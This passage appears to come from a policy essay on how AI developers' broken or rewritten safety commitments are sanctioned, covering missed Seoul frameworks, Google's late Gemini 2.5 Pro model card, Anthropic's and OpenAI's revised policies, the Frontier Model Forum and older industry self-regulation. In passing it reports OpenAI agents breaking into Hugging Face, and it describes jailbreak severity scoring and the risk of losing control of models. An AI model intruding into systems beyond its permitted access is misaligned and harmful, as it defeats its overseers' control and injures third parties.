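It is harder to dispute that some companies missed the Seoul deadline. Nine days after it passed, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, reported that ten of the sixteen signatories, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had not fully met the commitment. That count includes companies with incomplete frameworks as well as those with none. The group gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic, though these grades reflect one advocacy group's opinion of the frameworks' quality. Even the companies that had published frameworks were often vague about which risks they would refuse to accept.

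METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. This count is easier to check because it covers only whether a framework existed. Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, bringing the total to twenty, so at least eight signatories had not published a framework.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest case of a framework that came late. In February 2025 it had only a draft, with a promise to revise it within three months. It missed that second date too. The finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the deadline that xAI had accepted in Seoul. In the meantime it had released a new model, Grok 4, in July without a safety report, as an article in TIME noted. The framework was supposed to govern exactly this kind of decision.

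xAI seems to have faced only criticism for the delay, and it went on releasing models. It's doubtful that the criticism produced the framework, because critics had been complaining since February and the framework didn't appear until August. The European Union's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect that month, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. The legal deadline fits the timing better, although the two influences can't be separated from one case.

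xAI's framework still has serious gaps. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, faults it because no procedure connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. By the test of publication, xAI is now compliant. But the Seoul commitment was to hold back a model whose risks were too high, and a framework without such a procedure gives little assurance of that.

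### Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had a framework well before the Paris summit, but it missed a commitment on a single model. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers describe how they built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) argued on 9 April that this broke the White House commitment to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the state of the art. Google could not easily argue that the model fell below that threshold, because it had advertised that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

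Google defended the release as "experimental". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for full production. But according to TIME, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users a few days earlier. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text includes an exemption for experimental releases on that scale.

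The first model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google had found "significant" improvements in the model's abilities in areas including hacking, though not yet at a dangerous level. The model had therefore been in public use for 34 days before anyone outside the company could read the evidence that it was safe enough to release. A longer report followed in late June.

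The activist group PauseAI took up the case and protested outside the company's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* describes the protest as the group's biggest yet. On 29 August its UK branch published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and independent testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

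Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. It also gave TIME some of the information the letter had asked for, naming three outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and confirming that the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested the model. But Google had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it. The company had not answered an earlier press question about government testing, so the letter probably prompted these disclosures, which came five months late.

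It is debatable whether testing after release broke the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a company can argue that its own tests were enough. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* relies on this clause and on the one about explaining the role of outsiders. The second clause gives stronger support for the claim of a breach. The April documents mentioned third-party testers without naming them or saying whether the UK institute was among them, and it is hard to see how that explained the government's role.

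Google faced no formal penalty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed on the market. The British government had no law to apply. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in July 2024, had said during that year's election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but the government had since delayed its plans for regulation. The consequences for Google were a protest, some hostile press coverage and the effort of answering questions. Nobody has shown that it lost customers or contracts as a result.

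Other companies did much the same but attracted less attention. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first model card. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Nolan found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was nearby. Campaigners can therefore end up publicizing the failures of whichever company is easiest to reach, whereas the guards on a shared canal watched everyone who drew water from it.

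### Did publicity bring late compliance?

The missed commitments with known dates differ widely in how long the delay lasted.

| Missed commitment | Due | Delivered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety report for Deep Research | On release, February 2025 | 22 days after release | 22 days |
| Google's safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro | On release, 25 March 2025 | Brief card 16 April, detailed results 28 April | 22 to 34 days |
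| xAI's safety framework | 10 February 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 191 days |
| Mistral's and Z.ai's safety frameworks | 10 February 2025 | Unpublished on 3 June 2026 | At least 478 days |

The commitments didn't specify how soon a report had to follow a release, so the due dates for the two model reports are an interpretation. The natural reading is that safety results should be available when the public starts using the model.

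Google's case is the best evidence that publicity works. Google published its first model card a week after Fortune's article, while the model was still a preview, although Doshi had said the card would wait for the production launch. No law required the card at that point. Google may have planned the earlier date all along, but pressure is a plausible explanation. The task was also easy, because Google had already run the tests and only had to write them up.

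A safety framework demands more of companies, and publicity has a poor record of getting them to publish one. Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 index signed the Seoul commitments. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks. France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had still published none almost 16 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks that the five published or updated to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU. But law doesn't explain everything either, since Mistral has signed the EU's whole code of practice and still has no published framework.

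The institute's grades have not generally improved with repeated public scoring. Seven outside reviewers graded each company on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Eight of the nine companies were also graded in the previous edition, in winter 2025. Since then, Meta's grade has risen, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, and the other three are unchanged. The comparison is rough because the new edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Still, more than one grade should have risen if scorecards were putting strong pressure on companies.

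The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, sees more progress than the grades suggest. He told Axios that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions", citing as evidence that five of the nine companies had answered its questionnaire, whereas few had shown interest at first (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). But answering questions is a weak sign of better conduct, because four of those five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause development near dangerous thresholds, according to the index.

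The companies with the worst grades are also the least likely to take part in such exercises. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the questionnaire. None of the four submitted a report for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) either, so the researchers prepared reports for them. Anthropic didn't submit one to Stanford, so missing a single exercise is weak evidence that a company resists public scoring. Missing both is stronger evidence, and it suggests that public scoring has the least influence on the companies that most need to improve.

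Companies can also reject the scorer. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, who leave customers to add the safety controls they need. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A company's customers may therefore discount the grades, even if they are accurate. It is harder to dismiss the fact that Mistral promised a framework by February 2025 and had not published one by June 2026.

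### Publicity as a first rung

There is a reasonable case for starting with publicity, which is cheap, needs no court, and suits breaches probably caused by haste or carelessness. In Ostrom's account, small fines also depended largely on exposure. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an earlier scorecard that rated telecommunications and technology companies on their respect for users' rights. Its author interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and concluded that the ratings had given social movements clear and newsworthy information. On this view, a scorecard can work even if companies ignore their grades, because it gives information to people who can put pressure on them.

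PauseAI similarly wanted to hold Google to account partly to help future AI regulation pass, and Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working". Legislators who want a stronger law can use a public record of broken promises as evidence. Britain still had no such law when the letter appeared, so publicity had not yet led to a harsher penalty in this case.

The opposing view is that publicity alone isn't really a sanction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard definition of accountability with three parts: others can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. The scorecards provide much of the observation. The parliamentarians' letter did a little to make Google justify itself, though Google was free to ignore it. Nobody had the power to impose consequences.

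Without it, a company can treat the criticism as a normal part of business. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project warned that companies could profit from the good reputation that safety promises bring "while failing to follow through on them". A company that signs in May 2024 gets favourable coverage at once, and the bad coverage nine months later may merely cancel that out, leaving its reputation no worse than if it had never made the promise.

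Publicity about broken promises can also discourage other companies from making or keeping them. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so no one can accuse them of breaking those commitments. The institute's index reduces this unfairness to signatories by grading non-signatories too. When a report showed that ten of sixteen companies had fallen short, those that had met the deadline learned that they were in the minority. By Ostrom's reasoning, knowing this makes people less willing to comply.

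The record supports using publicity as a first response when a company that cares what governments and customers think is late with paperwork. Publicity worked tolerably well on Google, which had a framework and needed little effort to produce the missing document. It did much less where compliance required a company to set limits on its own models. None of these cases shows whether publicity would stop a dangerous release, from which a company could gain far more than it would lose through embarrassment.

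Better drafting would make publicity more effective. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what evidence will count as fulfilment, and that companies report on each one after a set period, such as six months. Because the Seoul commitments had a deadline, anyone could see that xAI was late. Google, however, could say that an "experimental" model did not need a report yet. The fixed timetable and plain definition of deployment that the parliamentarians requested would have closed that loophole.

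But a clearer promise doesn't create a stronger sanction for breaking it. When xAI missed its second deadline in May 2025, it faced only more of the criticism it had already ignored in February.

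## Pledges rewritten before they could be broken

xAI left its Seoul promise unchanged while it missed the deadline, so critics could compare what it had promised with what it did. A developer can avoid that comparison by changing the promise first. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause development with a much narrower one. OpenAI had given itself room for a similar change in April 2025. Both companies had reserved the right to revise their policies, so on a literal reading neither change was a breach.

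### The old pledge and its replacement

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. ASL-3 security protects a model's weights against criminals and most other non-state attackers. If a model in training became capable enough to need that protection before the safeguards were ready, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

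Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so by 2026 the pledge mattered mainly for the next level, ASL-4. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI research would need at least ASL-4 security, which has to stop theft by states. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 in detail.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no general duty to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one.

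Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but this promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then match those measures, and delay until it can.

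Neither promise applies if a rival with weak safeguards is level with Anthropic, because Anthropic then has no lead and its competitors are not all careful. They also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell how close the rival is. But a company is probably most tempted to cut corners in a close race against a careless rival.

The old pledge also had an exception based on competitors' behavior. A footnote in version 2.2 said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, a company that knows little about its rivals may continue, whereas the old policy required it to pause.

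### What Anthropic added

Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving security and other safeguards, and grades its own progress. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify them. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

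The Roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic had promised that by January 2027 it would develop an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, based on its own comparison.

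These duties mostly concern disclosure. Anthropic describes the Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". It must either keep the safeguards described in a Risk Report or report that they have changed, so it can weaken a safeguard without a breach if it discloses the change. A late Risk Report, however, would be a clear procedural breach.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes this remark.

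Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the new policy. First, danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND reported that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

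Uncertainty about thresholds is a weak reason to drop a pause. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in May 2025 and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, at what it calls a reasonable cost. The impossibility of the strictest safeguards is a better reason, but only if pausing until they exist would do more harm than good. That depends on competition, and Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", so it acted on a forecast. Its defenders can reply that changing the policy early was more honest than waiting until a valuable model was ready for release.

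The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance. But he argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises people had relied on, and made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. An employee who joined because of the pledge, for example, cannot get those years back. On this view, a company can be to blame for revising a policy even if it had the right to revise it.

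The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, is more sympathetic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, reviewed an early draft of Anthropic's new policy. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) relays his comment to TIME that the change was a sign Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. If he is right, the rewrite is a warning sign whether or not it was justified.

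### When a revision is justified

Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy in 2023, when language models did little more than chat, and some of its rules were mistakes. One of these, described in the revision log on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026), was a promise to test models with a safety buffer, so that the company would have warning well before a model acquired dangerous abilities. Anthropic later found that it couldn't predict the size of that buffer with any confidence. Keeping the rule would have meant claiming more precision than the tests had.

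Another case from the same log is harder to judge. The policy required new tests every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic finished one set three days late. It disclosed the delay, said the extra time had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months. The new interval may well be better, since rushed tests are a problem, but Anthropic chose it after missing the old deadline.

A company has the strongest case for revising a pledge when new evidence shows that a safeguard does little to reduce risk. The company usually has the best access to that evidence and can publish it for others to check. Its case is weaker when the safeguard works but has become too expensive, because the company saves money while other people bear much of the added risk. Anthropic's argument about competition is partly about expense, although the company presents it as a claim about what is safest for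 the world.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, kept the company's requirements but allowed OpenAI to lower them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

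| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Pause if required safeguards are missing | No general duty to pause | Required safeguards stay in force |
| Effect of a careless rival | Anthropic may lower its requirements | Neither promise to delay applies if the rival is close | OpenAI may lower its requirements |
| Main conditions | Acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | Explain the role of competition in a Risk Report | Confirm the facts, announce the change, and stay safer than the rival |

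OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's new policy because it puts the burden on the company that wants to do less. But OpenAI still decides whether it has met the conditions. The test of overall risk also protects less if several companies apply it separately. Suppose a careless release creates a 10% chance of a disaster, and four other developers then lower their safeguards. Each could add one percentage point and call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the chance to about 14%.

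In the race modelled by Han and colleagues, developers likewise skip precautions when a rival refuses to pledge. A clause like OpenAI's makes that reaction company policy, though with limits the model lacks. Lowering safeguards under the clause is not a breach, so a penalty for breaches would not apply.

### What the changes cost the companies

The clearest consequence for Anthropic was bad publicity. PC Gamer described the pledge to pause as the company's core commitment and reported that Anthropic had dropped it, but did not mention the narrower promise to delay. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

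Anthropic's grade in the Future of Life Institute's index stayed the same despite the weaker pledge and this publicity. The index covers many other subjects, so a stable grade doesn't mean the reviewers approved of the change. But a reader who looked only at the grades would not have known that the pledge had been weakened.

OpenAI's clause also drew press criticism when it appeared, but no known formal penalty. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, a US group that campaigns for AI regulation, says that all three leading developers walked back or worked around their safety commitments over two years, and that no external standard prevented this. The US government did restrict Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026, but ARI treats this as improvised licensing rather than a penalty for the new policy. It is harder to tell whether either change led staff or customers to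 leave, because people who leave often have several reasons.

Anthropic has partly softened the change. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in situations the policy did not cover. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Anthropic could keep this promise without pausing, as long as it had strongly considered doing so.

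Other changes in version 3.4 went the opposite way. Anthropic used to give fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to give them to only 200 employees, although the rest still receive a version with few redactions. Anthropic also clarified when a model counts as highly capable. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but a shortage of chips halved it, overall progress would be unchanged, and the model would not cross the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture runaway acceleration, which is sensible. But its promises to delay depend on the same definition, so they would not apply in this example.

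Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim that it can act cautiously without a binding pledge. However, the pause covers general release, whereas the old pledge also covered training. Because the pause is voluntary, outsiders also have no promise to enforce if the company ends it early. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back". The essay also proposes principles for legislation.

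### Why penalties for breach don't reach a rewrite

If a company weakens a commitment before doing something that would have broken it, there is no first offence to penalise, and the penalties for repeat offences never apply. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter and others made it weaker, but none would count as a previous offence.

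Harsher fines don't solve this problem. In the earlier example, releasing without the promised safeguards earns the developer 50 but carries an expected fine of 60, for an expected loss of 10. If the developer can rewrite the promise first, it avoids the fine, and if the bad publicity costs it 5, it gains 45. Doubling the fine makes a breach even less attractive but doesn't change the gain from a rewrite. Higher fines may even encourage companies to rewrite early or to promise very little in the first place.

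If every rewrite counted as a breach, a company that found a mistake in its policy would face the same penalty for correcting it openly as for quietly ignoring it, and outsiders would be less likely to notice if it ignored the mistake. Mowshowitz and GovAI disagree about how much blame Anthropic deserves, but both prefer an open change to a secret one. Any penalty for a rewrite should therefore be lower than the penalty for hiding a breach, and a well-founded correction should carry no penalty.

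### Rules that could apply to a rewrite

A notice period would keep the old promise in force for a fixed time after a company announced a weaker one. Anthropic has weakened its rule on notice. Version 2.2 required the company to publish changes before they took effect, while version 3.0 allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. With 90 days' notice, the old pledge would have lasted until 25 May, giving staff, customers and legislators time to object.

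Requiring advance notice of a change would do little if a company could wait and then release the model it had in mind. A stronger rule would apply the old commitment to any model already in training when the company announced the change. The company could still adopt a weaker policy for later models, but not for one that was about to fail the existing test. Stricter safeguards and simple clarifications should take effect at once. The rule would also need an exception for commitments that turned out to be dangerous, and someone other than the company would have to decide when it applied.

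Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that the company describes as external. Since February 2026, the trust has gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic also needs the trust's approval for the Risk Report itself if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. The trust still can't veto a weaker policy, though giving it that power would be a fairly small step.

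Such a veto would still leave the decision with a body that one company created. Rost judges the legitimacy of power by whether the people affected by a decision can challenge and override it, and the public can do neither when a developer rewrites its policy. ARI wants government to set the standards, with input from developers. This would stop a company from relaxing its own legal duties, but regulators may lack the expertise to revise technical rules quickly. Requiring competitors' approval seems worse, since they could welcome a change that let them weaken their own policies too.

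The least intrusive option is to require companies to report any weakening of their commitments. A company would have to list each safeguard it removed, give the evidence for removing it, and say whether any current or planned model would have failed the old rule. California's SB 53 already requires developers to publish and justify material changes to the frameworks it covers, though they have 30 days to do so. Anthropic handles its duties under that law in a separate compliance framework, so it can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the document the law covers.

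Anthropic's records show why the content of such a report matters. When Anthropic amended a single footnote on insider threats in May 2025, it published a marked-up comparison and explained the change in a full paragraph. Version 3.0 rewrote the whole policy, but its change log entry has two sentences and a link to the announcement, and the list of versions offers no marked-up comparison. The announcement explains Anthropic's reasoning, but readers have to compare the two policies line by line to find out exactly which promises Anthropic dropped.

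## Exclusion from industry bodies: the Frontier Model Forum, chemical makers and nuclear operators

A developer that rewrites a promise may avoid being charged with breaking it, but other developers can still refuse to work with it. Ostracism and banishment were the harshest penalties in the Japanese villages McKean studied. The Frontier Model Forum is the group best placed to impose something similar among AI developers. It has existed only since 2023 and is not publicly known to have excluded anyone, so most of the evidence on penalties among competitors comes from older industries. The American chemical industry relied on gentle pressure, while the nuclear industry used inspections and had the backing of a strong regulator.

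### What the Frontier Model Forum could take away

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a record on safety, which includes publishing guidelines on risk, supporting outside evaluations, and having review processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024.

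The members also run the Forum. Their representatives make up the operating board and their fees fund the organisation, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's *Our purpose* sets out an early plan for an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, but the newer description of its governance mentions only the operating board. If the board ever voted on expelling a company, most voters would be that company's direct competitors.

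The Forum's public description of its rules does not mention any power to warn, suspend or expel a member. Its bylaws may contain one, as those of many trade associations do, and failing to meet the membership conditions, for example by abolishing safety reviews, would be grounds for using it. But the conditions are undemanding, since Anthropic and OpenAI could both weaken their policies and still have reviews that may delay a release.

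A company expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would keep its models, chips and customers, but it would lose access to information that members share. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards); threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Losing this information would be the main effect of expulsion, though the company would also lose its say in the Forum's best practices and probably suffer some embarrassment.

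Cutting off an offender's access to safety warnings is an awkward penalty because it can make the offender more dangerous. If one member discovers a new way to get weapons advice out of chatbots, the careless company most needs to hear about it. The other members would also stop receiving the expelled company's warnings. A better early penalty would suspend the offender's vote on the board, or its right to advertise its membership, and leave the exchange of warnings intact.

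Companies outside the Forum have not visibly suffered for it. xAI was not a member when it released Grok 4 without a safety report in July 2025, and Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai also built competitive models without being members. They may have missed useful warnings, though such a loss would be hard for the public to see. Still, if companies can succeed without ever joining, the threat of expulsion is unlikely to dissuade a member from a valuable release.

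OpenAI's closest rivals also kept working with it, rather than ostracizing it, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Two months later, OpenAI said it was creating a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). There may be good reasons for that cooperation.

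### A possible scale of seriousness

Graduated sanctions need an agreed way to tell a minor breach from a grave one, but each developer currently uses its own ratings. The draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which the Forum published in the second half of 2026, could help. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Two measure severity: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, and how many kinds of cyberattack it enables. The other two measure how easy the jailbreak is to find and how easy it is to use. The four scores are combined into a rating from low to critical.

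Capability gain matters most, and it limits the effect of the other scores. Getting a model to help flood a website with traffic adds little capability, because criminals can already buy that service. A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if it makes the model about as useful for cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards.

This scale would need changes before anyone could base penalties on it. The draft covers only cyberattacks. It is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime. The baseline also moves as other tools improve, so the same jailbreak could score 3 in 2026 and 0 in 2028. A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first, but a penalty should probably depend on what the developer knew at the time.

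The draft also rates a flaw rather than a company's conduct, so a careful developer could get a critical rating for a jailbreak that nobody could have foreseen. A scale for jailbreaks also doesn't fit a case where a model attacks someone without a user tricking it. A fuller scale would need separate scores for the danger and for the developer's fault.

### Responsible Care without expulsions

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded to the disaster in 1989 by creating Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

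The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of persistent offenders, but it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

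King and Lenox tested whether this was enough, using federal pollution records from 1987 to 1996. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the plants.

To compare plants that released different chemicals, King and Lenox weighted each pound by its toxicity. The weight was 1 divided by the size of spill, in pounds, that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. They then estimated how much a plant of the same size in the same line of business would be expected to release that year:

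relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions.

A positive figure meant a plant was dirtier than expected. King and Lenox averaged these figures across each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly than non-members. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about their old rate.

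The evidence that membership made companies worse is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster than non-members on toxic releases. The study did not measure accidents or emergency planning, which the codes also covered.

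King and Lenox suspect that some companies with bad records joined so that they could point to their membership after an accident, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't seem to have attracted the worst performers, since its six members had the best scores in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. However, those scores measured disclosure, so they aren't directly comparable to the pollution records, which measured what the plants released.

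### Stronger pressure on chemical makers

The association became stricter as the period King and Lenox studied was ending. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes steps that amount to the milder half of a set of graduated sanctions. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and it began naming laggards to one of its committees. Board members and staff then contacted those companies and urged them to do more. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and send every member the ranking.

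Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. The association maintained that it had expelled nobody. An offender can easily escape the pressure by resigning, and can still benefit from much of the association's lobbying afterwards. The association loses the company's membership fees, so a trade body has a financial reason not to push very hard.

Outside checks came more slowly. From 1994 members could choose to have their management systems examined by a consultant's team that included someone from the local community. The team checked, for example, that a company had a documented plan for a chemical spill in transit, but not whether the plan worked. By October 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the industry's reply to the study, reported in the Duke Chronicle's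 *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's work with helping the programme achieve its promise. Compulsory outside checks address the weakness they identified. But their data, which end in 1996, can't show whether certified companies went on to pollute less. Lenox also told the Duke Chronicle that the industry's general improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production, and both could have continued without certification.

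### Peach Bottom and the nuclear operators

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visited members' plants and rated them, with 5 as the worst rating. They gave a 5 to Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. More than a year later, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

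INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. John Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC. It shows how INPO and the NRC increased the pressure in parallel.

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and tells the chief executive | |
| December 1985 to January 1986 | Inspects early, gives the lowest rating (5), and writes to the chief executive | |
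| April 1986 | Makes a follow-up visit and meets the chief executive privately | |
| June 1986 | | Fines the company $200,000 and asks its leaders to a meeting |
| October to November 1986 | Inspects early again and raises the rating to 4 | Its chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| April 1987 | Forms a panel of five industry advisers at the company's request | |
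| August to September 1987 | Briefs the board committee and lowers the rating to 5 | Questions the recovery plan |
| January 1988 | Asks the company to send Pate's letter to its insurer, co-owners, regulator and directors | |

The fine was for repeated errors by licensed operators, which the NRC blamed partly on staff complacency. Robert Gallo's *Enforcement History* lists the regulator's formal actions against the plant, going back to April 1981. Despite these measures, operators slept, played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room, and a witness said that on one occasion everyone there was asleep.

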